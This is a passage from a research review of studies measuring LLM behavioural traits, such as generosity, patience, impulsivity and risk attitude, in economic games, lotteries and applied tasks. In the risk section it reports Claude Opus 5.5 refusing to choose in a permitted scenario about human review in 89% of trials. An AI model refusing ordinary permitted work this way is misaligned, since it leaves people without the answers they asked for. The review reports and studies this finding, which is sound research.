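*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested how much the description matters, using the four social games and three other tasks: a choice between two lotteries, a game with two players and two options each, and a "beauty contest", in which players try to name the number closest to some multiple of the group's average. Each task had 40 payoff-equivalent versions, which tell different stories but have identical choices and payoffs. ChatGPT wrote most of them. In one version of the dictator game the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project. In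 both, the player can give any amount to "Recipient #27", an anonymous person assigned at random.

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1 Nano each played every version many times with different amounts of money. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to a set of versions to predict the model's choice from the payoffs alone. They applied this formula to a version they had left out and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that version.

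Suppose a model gives half its money in most of the stories, so the first formula is "gift = 0.5 × endowment". If it gives 40% in the story left out, the second formula is "gift = 0.4 × endowment". For an endowment of $1,000, the formulas predict gifts of $500 and $400. If the story made no difference, the predictions would be the same, apart from noise.

Dong and colleagues measured the disagreement with *total variation distance*, the share of one distribution that would have to move to turn it into another:

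TV = ½ × Σ |*P* − *Q*|.

If one formula makes 50% low predictions and 50% high ones, and the other makes 80% low and 20% high, then 30% of the predictions would have to move for the two distributions to match, so the distance is 0.3. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the study, each item in the distribution is a pair: a prediction, sorted into one of up to 20 ranges, and the choice the model made.

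| Task | Possible answers | Mean distance | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Two-option game | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Beauty contest | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | 301 to 2,001 | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | 251 to 2,001 | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.525 | −0.044 |

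The average distance over all seven tasks was 0.349. The four social games had the largest distances, while lottery choices barely depended on the story by this measure. Dong and colleagues suggest that stories about sharing and cooperation prompt the model to interpret the situation, whereas a lottery is mostly numbers.

### How large is the effect of the story?

The actual choices are the same in both distributions, so the distance of 0.525 comes entirely from the predictions and doesn't mean that the model changed more than half of its choices. The typical prediction error was larger when the formula came from other stories, by about 3.6% in the ultimatum game, 2.9% in the trust game and 0.3% in the lottery task.

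The distance may also exaggerate the contrast between the social games and the lotteries, because it depends on how many answers are possible. With only two, many cases share the same answer, so a prediction that moves out of a range is often replaced by another that moves in. When the model can name any of a thousand amounts, far fewer cases share an answer and the moves don't cancel out. If predictions were spread evenly and all shifted by half the width of a range, the distance would be about 0.5 if every answer were different, but only a few hundredths with two possible answers. The contrast is smaller in the prediction errors, which increased by 2.6% for the two-option game, close to the figure for the trust game and more than for the dictator game.

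The story still matters. In a further test, Dong and colleagues predicted choices from the payoffs alone and then from the payoffs and the story together. Adding the story explained another 7.6% of the variation on average when the models answered without reasoning, and 3.4% when they reasoned first. Figures this small can still reflect a meaningful effect, because the endowment in the dictator game ranged from $250 to $2,000 and a model with more money usually gives more. If a model gave 50% in half the stories and 40% in the rest, a difference most researchers would call a change in generosity, adding the story would explain only about another 6% of the variation.

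A trait score from one wording of a social game may reflect the wording as much as the model. For example, a researcher who concludes that a model is fairly generous because it gives away 40% of a surprise bonus is assuming that it would give away a similar share of leftover project funds.

### Reasoning helps most where the answer can be calculated

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell by about 80% in the two-option game, where a model can work through the payoffs, but rose by about 21% in the ultimatum game. Llama 3.1 70B became less sensitive to the story in the trust game and more sensitive to it in the ultimatum game.

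Dong and colleagues think reasoning can either draw attention to the payoffs or give the model more opportunity to elaborate on the story. Talk of fairness doesn't by itself explain the difference between the ultimatum game and the public goods game. What seems fair may depend on the story, but the written reasoning mentioned fairness 89% of the time in the ultimatum game and 96% of the time in the public goods game, where the distance went down.

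DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was also tested on the three tasks that aren't about sharing. Its average distances were 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for the two-option game, close to the best of the other models on each. It played none of the four social games, so these results don't show whether a stronger reasoning model would share money more consistently. The ultimatum results are a reason to doubt that it would, since no calculation settles how much to offer.

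### People respond to stories too

People, like models, are sensitive to wording. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 61 dictator game experiments with people, in which the emotional tone of the instructions helped to explain how much they gave. A model that plays differently when the story changes may therefore still have traits, as people do.

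Models also respond to changes that would mean little to a person. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which doesn't change the strategic problem. This changed Grok's cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points. Even large increases in real-money stakes usually have modest effects on people, and those effects tend to go in the same direction for any given game. The five models in this study often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came at scales so small that no person would notice a difference in the stakes. The models therefore don't seem to be just copying a human reaction to high stakes.

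A more serious objection to Dong and colleagues' experiment is that changing the story can change what is fair. They argue that a model aligned with its user should ignore everything except the payoffs. But their basic ultimatum prompt describes the other player as "another anonymous participant", while the rewritten ones describe "a collaborator who was also involved in the work". A collaborator has a claim to the money that a stranger doesn't, so it is reasonable to offer the collaborator more.

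The 40 rewritten versions all keep the collaborator, but they differ in other ways. In one, the money is an advance for a book the two players wrote together, and in another it is a research grant. In some of the trust game's stories, the money already belongs to a business the two players share, so keeping it all is closer to taking a partner's money than to declining to invest. Someone who cares about who earned the money might not see these versions as equivalent, even though the dollar amounts are.

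Researchers could test this by asking people what split would be fair in each version, then checking whether the models give more where people think they should. If they do, the changes in their choices could come from a consistent sense of fairness. If giving varies just as much between stories that people judge alike, the wording itself is the more likely cause. In either case, a percentage from a single story would be a poor summary of the model's generosity.

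Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* rewrote its public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B's contributions hardly changed, from 93.5% to 94.0%, while the share of free-riders among players run by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Llama ranked as the more cooperative model in both versions, though a researcher who used only one would have misjudged how selfish o1-mini was. But when models react in opposite directions to a change of units, as they did in the payoff-scaling study, which of two models is more cooperative can depend on the units.

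## Tests of impulsivity: delayed rewards and learning from losses

Tests of impulsivity measure how a player weighs a reward now against a better result later. In delay discounting tasks, the player chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one after a wait. To do well in the Iowa Gambling Task, the player has to stop choosing from decks of cards that pay well at first but lose money in the long run.

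### Putting a number on impatience

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today, and k is the discount rate. If someone is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 30 days, then 50 = 100/(1 + 30k), so k is 1/30, or about 0.033 per day. A more impatient person has a higher k.

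Under the formula, people can also change their minds. If both rewards move 60 days further away, the $50 is worth 50/3, or about $17, to the same person, and the $100 is worth 100/4, or $25, so waiting becomes the better option. Economists often use V = A/(1 + δ)^t instead, where δ is a yearly rate and t is in years. With this version, preferences never reverse, because an extra delay shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

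A standard questionnaire by the psychologist Kirby estimates k from 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. Someone who takes the $31 has a k above about 0.25.

### What waiting could mean for a model

People have reason to dislike waiting, since they go without the money in the meantime and might never receive it. A language model doesn't live through the 30 days. It writes its answer, the conversation usually ends, and it receives neither reward, so it gives up nothing by choosing "later". Stevens distinguished choosing a delayed reward from sticking with that choice while a temptation is in view. A model that answers one question only makes the choice, with no obvious temptation.

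A language model's choices between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones can be used to calculate a discount rate, k, but those choices could come from something other than impatience, such as a guess about what most people would choose, a comparison with bank interest, or a stock phrase about the value of having money now.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a betting task for language models. The original task offers the possible bets one after another, partly to identify people who can't wait for the one they want. Li and colleagues showed all the bets at once because they considered tests of impulsive behaviour "not applicable to LLMs".

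Impulsivity has a clearer meaning when a model makes decisions for someone who has to live with the result. A financial assistant that always recommends the quick payout can harm its clients whether or not it feels any urge. A discount rate then describes the assistant's policy, and is worth measuring provided it stays the same from one question to the next.

### From impatient models to patient ones

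*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) describes an early test that offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The test used nine delays, seven interest rates from 5% to 200% a year, and 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 16% of the time. A person with a yearly discount rate of 28%, a figure from a Danish study, would choose the later reward at four of the seven interest rates, or 57% of the time.

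GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the interest rate, so no discount rate could describe them. GPT-4's choices did depend on the interest rate, and its discount rate was around 200% a year, which makes a token in a year worth a third of a token now. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the rate to about 120–150%. The human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all found rates below 100%.

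These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 was impatient. The prompt instructed it to assume it was a survey participant, so its choices may have been predictions of how a participant would answer. The share of choices for the later reward also varied with the language, from 29% in Malay to 4.9% in Russian.

More recent results point the other way. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to small Qwen3 models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, which would make the models several times more patient.

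The researchers then tested the same models more closely by fixing today's reward and the delay and searching for the later reward at which the model would switch, up to 20 times today's amount. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning, it switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with an average k of 0.076. By this measure it was nearly six times as impatient as people.

When the model reasoned first, it switched on only 10 questions. In one case, it took $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. That choice implies a k above 2.7, about 200 times the human figure. When it played a heroin user, it sometimes contradicted itself, for example by explaining that it would prefer $14 today and then answering "later".

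The 8-billion-parameter model reacted differently to the same role. Heroin users tend to be more impulsive than other people, but with reasoning, the model chose the later reward on 22 of 27 questions and talked about recovery and self-control. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, which no discount rate would justify. It seems to have chosen this way because it was acting out a story about a patient in treatment.

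### Does a longer wait call for a larger reward?

Whatever someone's level of patience, they should normally want more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this in models that reason before answering. They fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium),

where the premium is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one, and σ turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at

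premium = −(b₀ + b₁ × delay)/b₂.

If longer delays make a model less willing to wait, b₁ is negative and the premium it requires rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, the premium it required fell as the delay grew, like that of someone who wants 20% extra to wait a month but only 10% extra to wait a year. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although it discounted short delays only weakly.

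Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when it chose between a lottery and a guaranteed amount. Perhaps the model associates long delays with investment, which people usually describe as wise. Tak and colleagues list time among the areas where reasoning models still differ systematically from people.

### Patience on instruction

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The models were then given eight numbered choices between earlier and later payments of up to 20 cents, and replied with the number of the first choice in which they would wait for the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after the delay. The instructions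 could shift it by at most 0.33.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

The answer format may have caused some of these failures. A patient player switches early and so gives a low number, which a model that associates "future" with large numbers would get backwards. The two models that did respond also became more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster, so measuring their patience in one scenario would be a poor guide to their choices in another.

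### The order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Each model saw the options in both orders. The table shows how often some of the models chose the ten-year option when the prompt set no deadline.

| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
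| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the ten-year option 62% of the time, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred the larger sum more consistently, but that needn't be a sign of patience either, since even the $100,000 amounts to a return of about 18% a year, which most investors would welcome.

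Other prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so only the six-month option could pay out in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first. This test has a correct answer, so it measures planning more than patience. Planning may matter more to someone who relies on a model's advice.

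The researchers also used several methods to trace this small model's preference between short-term and long-term options to layers 17 to 35. Adding a steering vector at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but the model's writing deteriorated when they steered it more strongly. They call this evidence suggestive. The same layers also carried unrelated information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so the researchers had not found a part of the model devoted to patience.

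### Four decks of cards

The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether people learn to avoid choices that are attractive but costly. In the version described in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players start with a $2,000 loan and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are large enough to make those decks lose money overall. According to *BioLLMAgent* (2026), half the cards in A and C carry a penalty, and a tenth of those in B and D do.

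Players know none of this at the start. Suppose ten cards from deck B pay $1,000 in total but carry one penalty of $1,250, while ten from deck D pay $500 and carry one penalty of $250. The player loses $250 on B and gains $250 on D, but someone who had drawn nine cards from each without a penalty would think B was twice as good. Psychologists developed the task for patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who kept choosing the bad decks. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B.

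### Five models that outscored people

Li and colleagues ran an 80-round version with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and with 120 people. They reworded the task and changed the payoffs, in case the models had been trained on the original. All five models outscored the people, and Claude had the highest median score.

To compare how the players learned, the researchers fitted a model with four parameters. In its standard form, an outcome *x* has the value

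*u*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain, and −λ|*x*|^α for a loss.

The player's estimate of the chosen deck then becomes

new estimate = *A* × old estimate + *u*(*x*),

while the estimates for the other decks just shrink by the factor *A*. Here α is sensitivity to the size of an outcome and λ is the extra weight on losses. *A*, which Li and colleagues call the learning rate, controls how long past results count. At 0.9, a result keeps 59% of its weight after five rounds, and at 0.5 it keeps 3%. The fourth parameter, *c*, measures how consistently the player picks the deck with the highest estimate.

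All five models had higher values than people for *A*, α and *c*. They therefore used more of their past results, reacted more to the size of an outcome and chose less randomly. All except GPT-4o also gave more weight to losses.

The fitted numbers don't show how the models decided, even though the last result makes the models look cautious. A model that added up the totals for each deck and always chose the best one would also receive a value for λ. Even a player who weighs gains and losses equally has reason to avoid the bad decks, because they lose money overall.

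Li and colleagues also varied GPT-4o's instructions, sometimes telling it to take or avoid risks, but its pattern of choices stayed broadly the same. Although they ran each variant only 10 times, the result is consistent with GPT-4o working out which deck pays best.

### Emotion and the design of the agent

Ho and colleagues tested whether emotion would affect the choices of four smaller open models, as it can in people. Each model first wrote a short scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played.

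Emotion had no significant effect on average, but anger changed how some models explored. When Qwen2.5-7B received only a record of past results, anger made it settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier. Anger had the opposite effect on GPT-oss-20b. These changes didn't consistently lead to better or worse choices later, even though settling early may look impulsive.

The design of the agent also affected how fast the models learned. Some versions saw only the record, some also wrote brief reasoning, and some kept short notes on strategy. The note-taking versions learned fastest, at a pace close to people's. Since keeping notes can improve the same model's score, the score doesn't measure the model's self-control.

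### Why a good score need not mean self-control

The task is hard for people partly because they have to remember dozens of results while resisting deck A, which pays $100 a card. In both studies, the models had a written record of earlier rounds, which they could use to estimate the average result for each deck. There is no evidence that they also had to resist deck A.

Li and colleagues' own comparison makes this point well. They also had a simple algorithm play, known as upper confidence bound. In its usual form, it chooses the deck with the highest value of

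average result + *b* × √(ln *t*/*n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of cards drawn from that deck, and *b* sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term is larger for decks it has rarely tried. This algorithm has no impulses to control, yet it played almost optimally, and four of the five language models came close to its score.

A model may also recognise the game. Ho and colleagues shuffled the decks but kept the famous amounts of $100, $50 and $2,000. Li and colleagues' changes make recognition less likely, but four decks with hidden penalties are still distinctive.

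Low scores are ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's intelligence often predicted their results better than their emotional intelligence did, so someone with no self-control problem may still do badly because they have trouble keeping track of the decks.

In gambling, raising the stakes to win back a loss is a more direct sign of trouble. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes replies in which a model that had just lost on a slot machine made recovering its money the new goal and sharply raised its bet. Such language became more common in all six models when the prompt involved a goal, and in five of them when they could vary their bets. Counting phrases doesn't show that a model has an urge to win back losses, though, and a player with a target to reach has a reason to bet more after falling behind.

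### The missing comparison with questionnaires

No published study appears to have given the same language model an impulsivity questionnaire and either of these tasks. Han and colleagues compared self-regulation scores with card choices, but their game involved neither waiting nor learning from losses.

Researchers routinely compare people's self-reported impulsivity with their behaviour in tasks. The participants in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) completed a delay discounting task, two impulsivity questionnaires and several other measures in about 25 minutes. One questionnaire was the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, whose 30 items cover attention, acting without thinking and failure to plan.

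The closest study of models is *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, which drew on the Barratt scale and two others. All 25 models rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most favoured impulsive actions. The researchers rewrote the scales' statements as recommendations to other people, and the actions were advice to users. In one case, a user who hadn't checked their savings or work schedule had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland. Grok 4 told them to book it, while all the human raters preferred to wait.

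This is a useful test of the advice models give, but the prompt limited replies to two sentences and required the model to choose a side. A model that would normally suggest checking the bank balance first had little room to do so. The results also don't show whether the same models would take $50 now over $100 in a month.

The missing study would be cheap to run, but the questionnaire would need checking first. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites research in which personality scales designed for people often failed to show the same structure in models, so the Barratt scale's three-part structure might not appear in them either. Some items are also hard to apply to models. *Core Components of Emotional Impulsivity* (2025) quotes the item "I make-up my mind quickly," but a model may answer at once or reason for several minutes, depending on a setting the user controls.

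## Risk attitudes in lotteries and applied decisions

A questionnaire can predict a model's attitude to risk only if the model has a consistent one, rather than being cautious with one gamble and bold with the next for no clear reason. Several recent studies test for this consistency without using self-descriptions, by comparing a model's choices with one another in lotteries and in tasks closer to the work that companies give to models.

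### From a choice to a number

Economists often summarise risk attitude with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r),

where x is the payoff. Someone with r = 0 is risk-neutral, a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk-seeking.

Suppose a person prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two options are equally good when 40^(1−r) is half of 100^(1−r), which happens at r ≈ 0.24, so this person's r must be higher. If the same person would rather gamble than take $30 for certain, r must also be below about 0.42. Researchers narrow the range by raising the sure amount in small steps until the person switches to it. The amount at which they switch is called the *certainty equivalent*.

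The formula predicts that multiplying every payoff by the same number won't change any choice, which researchers can test. A person with a constant r would therefore give up the same percentage of the average payoff to avoid risk, whatever the stakes.

A computer can fit a risk-aversion coefficient r to any set of choices, even random ones. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, therefore checked how well many kinds of utility function fit the lottery choices of six small open models. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Random guessing would get about 50%, so a value of r for the DeepSeek model would describe very little of its behaviour.

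### A model's own choices and its imitations of people

In some lottery studies, models predict what people would choose. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used surveys of 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and told the models to answer as that person.

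In Sydney, the average r was 0.42 for people's real choices, 1.39 for GPT-4o's imitations and 0.64 for o1-mini's. One of the Sydney gambles offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. A person with the real average r would value it at about 7.3, and one with GPT-4o's average r would value it at about 1.7. GPT-4o exaggerated people's caution in all four cities. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised its r for Nanjing from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the real value of 0.13.

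These numbers measure the models' predictions about other people's risk attitudes. A model could be risk-neutral itself and still predict that Sydney residents are risk-averse, so these numbers shouldn't be combined with estimates from a model's own choices.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did ask for the models' own preferences. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, and answered with one letter and no reasoning. The researchers fitted the formula

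V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. That range is wide enough to matter. Given a 10% return with a standard deviation of 20%, or a 14% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the least averse model would take the second portfolio and the most averse would take the first.

The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C and C over A). However, most models strongly favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical, and adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by showing every pair in both orders.

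Poor arithmetic can't explain this caution, because the prompt stated the expected returns. The models may be cautious because the topic is investment, and much writing about investment recommends prudence.

### Steady because they calculate

The broadest test so far is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). In its basic task, models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts varied in whole-token steps.

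Newer models were also more consistent. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed when the researchers reworded the gamble, reversed the options or changed the answer format. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers showed all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

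Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the two trends have the same cause. A model that calculates each option's average payoff and picks the highest will be risk-neutral, and it will give the same answer however the question is worded. Its consistency would then come from a calculation rather than anything like a temperament. Older models could usually do this calculation too. In most of them, nearly all the replies that chose an option with a lower average had stated an average, but the details of the scenario often outweighed it. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

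Even the steadiest models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, and the gamble always paid either half or one and a half times the average. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest, so it would accept roughly $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. In the formula above, its r would have to rise from about 0.75 to about 1.9. GPT-5.6 Sol went from giving up 0% to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. A bank that tested Sonnet 5 with small sums would underestimate how cautious it is with large ones.

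Some models' choices also depended on who benefited. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction between the two.

In 13 realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, it could choose between permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, saying it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. This is hardly risk aversion, since someone who doesn't want more of a thing has no reason to gamble for it. Opus 5 also turned down a pension fund with a higher average return, saying a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. That reasoning is closer to what economists mean by risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash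 were also cautious in the pension scenario.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. In the scenario about human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

A model that acts cautiously may dislike risk, or it may think the situation is dangerous. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations. Six models and 100 people did three tasks and rated the danger in each from 0 to 100.

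In the first task, they flew a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rated how dangerous the flight had been. The measure of caution was how often they moved up or down, compared with forward, while the wind was blowing. In the second, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs change, rated the patient's risk and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, they studied the price histories of three assets, rated the market's risk and divided their money between the assets. Putting a larger share in the most volatile asset counted as bolder.

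Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They then fitted a curve E(x) for each model, the average category it chose when it rated the danger at x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their measure of risk attitude is the area under this curve,

∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

which is between 1 and 5. A model that picks category 4 whenever it rates the danger below 0.5, and category 2 otherwise, scores 3. So does a model that always picks category 3. The steepness of the curve distinguishes them, and the researchers call this risk sensitivity.

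To test stability within a task, the researchers repeated three fixed situations 30 times each. Most models gave similar danger ratings each time, but Qwen3 Max's ratings in the drone task had a standard deviation of about half their average. The second column below gives the share of decisions that fell in a model's most common category when its danger ratings were similar, averaged over the tasks. The other columns rank the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6), based on 100 further trials per task with varied conditions.

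| Model | Same decision at similar danger ratings | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 80% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 96% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A model that made the same decision every time would score 100%, so a high percentage doesn't always indicate a considered attitude. Risk sensitivity was less stable than risk attitude, and the models' ranking on it changed from task to task.

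### How strong is the ranking?

The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that risk attitude is a property of most of the models they tested, not just of the tasks.

The researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing that it broke the pattern. It took the most risk of any model in the drone task and the least in the triage and investment tasks. With all six models included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is 0.33, though triage and investment still agree perfectly. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all three rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 1.00 to about 0.62 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Testing a seventh model in one task therefore wouldn't show whether it would behave like Grok 4 or like the other five.

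Still, chance is a poor explanation for the agreement among the other five models. Three random rankings of five models would all match about once in 14,400 tries. Even if the researchers could drop whichever of the six models didn't fit, all three rankings would match at most once in 2,400 tries.

A more serious problem is that the danger ratings are self-reports, and Meyer and colleagues found that many models tend to give high or low numbers regardless of the question. Suppose two models fly, triage and invest identically, but one rates every danger twice as high. At any given rating, that model faces a milder situation than the other and so acts more boldly, which raises its risk attitude score. A habit of giving high ratings could therefore make a model look bold in all three tasks. Comparing the models' actions in identical situations, without the ratings, would test this.

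In the drone task, the measure of caution may partly reflect how a model gets around walls, because the wind pushes the drone backwards or forwards along its row and moving up or down doesn't undo that. Models also rated the danger after the flight, so a model that had flown recklessly might rate the route as more dangerous because it had hit more walls.

Sun and colleagues also report that the models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, which they attribute to training. But six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same population. The researchers don't report how consistent people's rankings were across the three tasks, so it is unclear whether the models were more consistent than people.

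### Steady differences in poker

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* provides a partial check with a different task. Six models played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 played about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro played between 18% and 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions. When the six models played one another, four kept much the same style, but GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously.

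The styles affected the results. In mixed games, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%, when an equal share would be about 17%. (This counts hands, not chips, so it doesn't show who made the most money.)

The models also differed in how they reacted as the largest forced bet rose in three steps from 10 chips to 200. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played about 5 percentage points fewer of its hands and raised 3 points less often. GPT-5.4 raised nearly 4 points less often but played only about 2 points fewer of its hands. Gemini barely changed, even when the researchers cut its starting chips from 1,000 to 100 and left its opponents' unchanged. This could mean that its strategy suits all these conditions, or that it ignores information that should matter.

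If each company's models had one general attitude to risk, they should rank similarly in poker and in Sun and colleagues' tasks. OpenAI's model was the boldest or close to it in both studies. But Claude Sonnet was the most cautious of the five models that kept their order in Sun and colleagues' tasks, and in poker it was bolder than the models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The studies used different versions of the models, so this mismatch is not clear evidence against a general attitude, but it is consistent with the weak transfer that Kocielnik and colleagues found between the card and balloon tasks.

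### How a questionnaire can miss steady differences

A questionnaire can't predict even steady differences in behaviour if all the models give much the same answers, as Sakai and colleagues' three GPT models did on agreeableness. Wang and colleagues' six models also scored similarly, between 22.7 and 27.8, on a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. All six fell in the "average" band, yet the utility function that best fitted their lottery choices varied between models.

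A questionnaire can also make a model seem to like risk when it is only maximising its average payoff. One question on the test offers $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest average payoff, at $5,000, so a model that always maximises the average would choose it and get the boldest score. In the card task, the same model would turn no cards on most of the boards and look timid. Its boldness score would therefore be a poor guide to its play in the card task, even though it followed the same rule in both.

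The caution of a model like Opus 5 depends on what is at stake and for whom, so a single score would average over differences that may be quite predictable. The model might consistently be very cautious about its own autonomy and nearly risk-neutral about tokens, and a general question about taking risks would capture neither attitude.

Most of the evidence for steady behaviour comes from studies that didn't give the models a personality questionnaire, so it can't directly show how well one would have predicted that behaviour. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one almost risk-neutral and one clearly risk-averse, and on new portfolios both versions' β came within about 13% of its target. Giving both versions the same questionnaire would be a cleaner test, because the difference in how they invest is already known. Betley and colleagues' models trained to take risks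 described themselves as risk-seeking, but the questions closely matched their training. It would be more informative to ask Buchanan and Foster's two versions broader questions about caution and self-control.

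## Other explanations for a match or a mismatch

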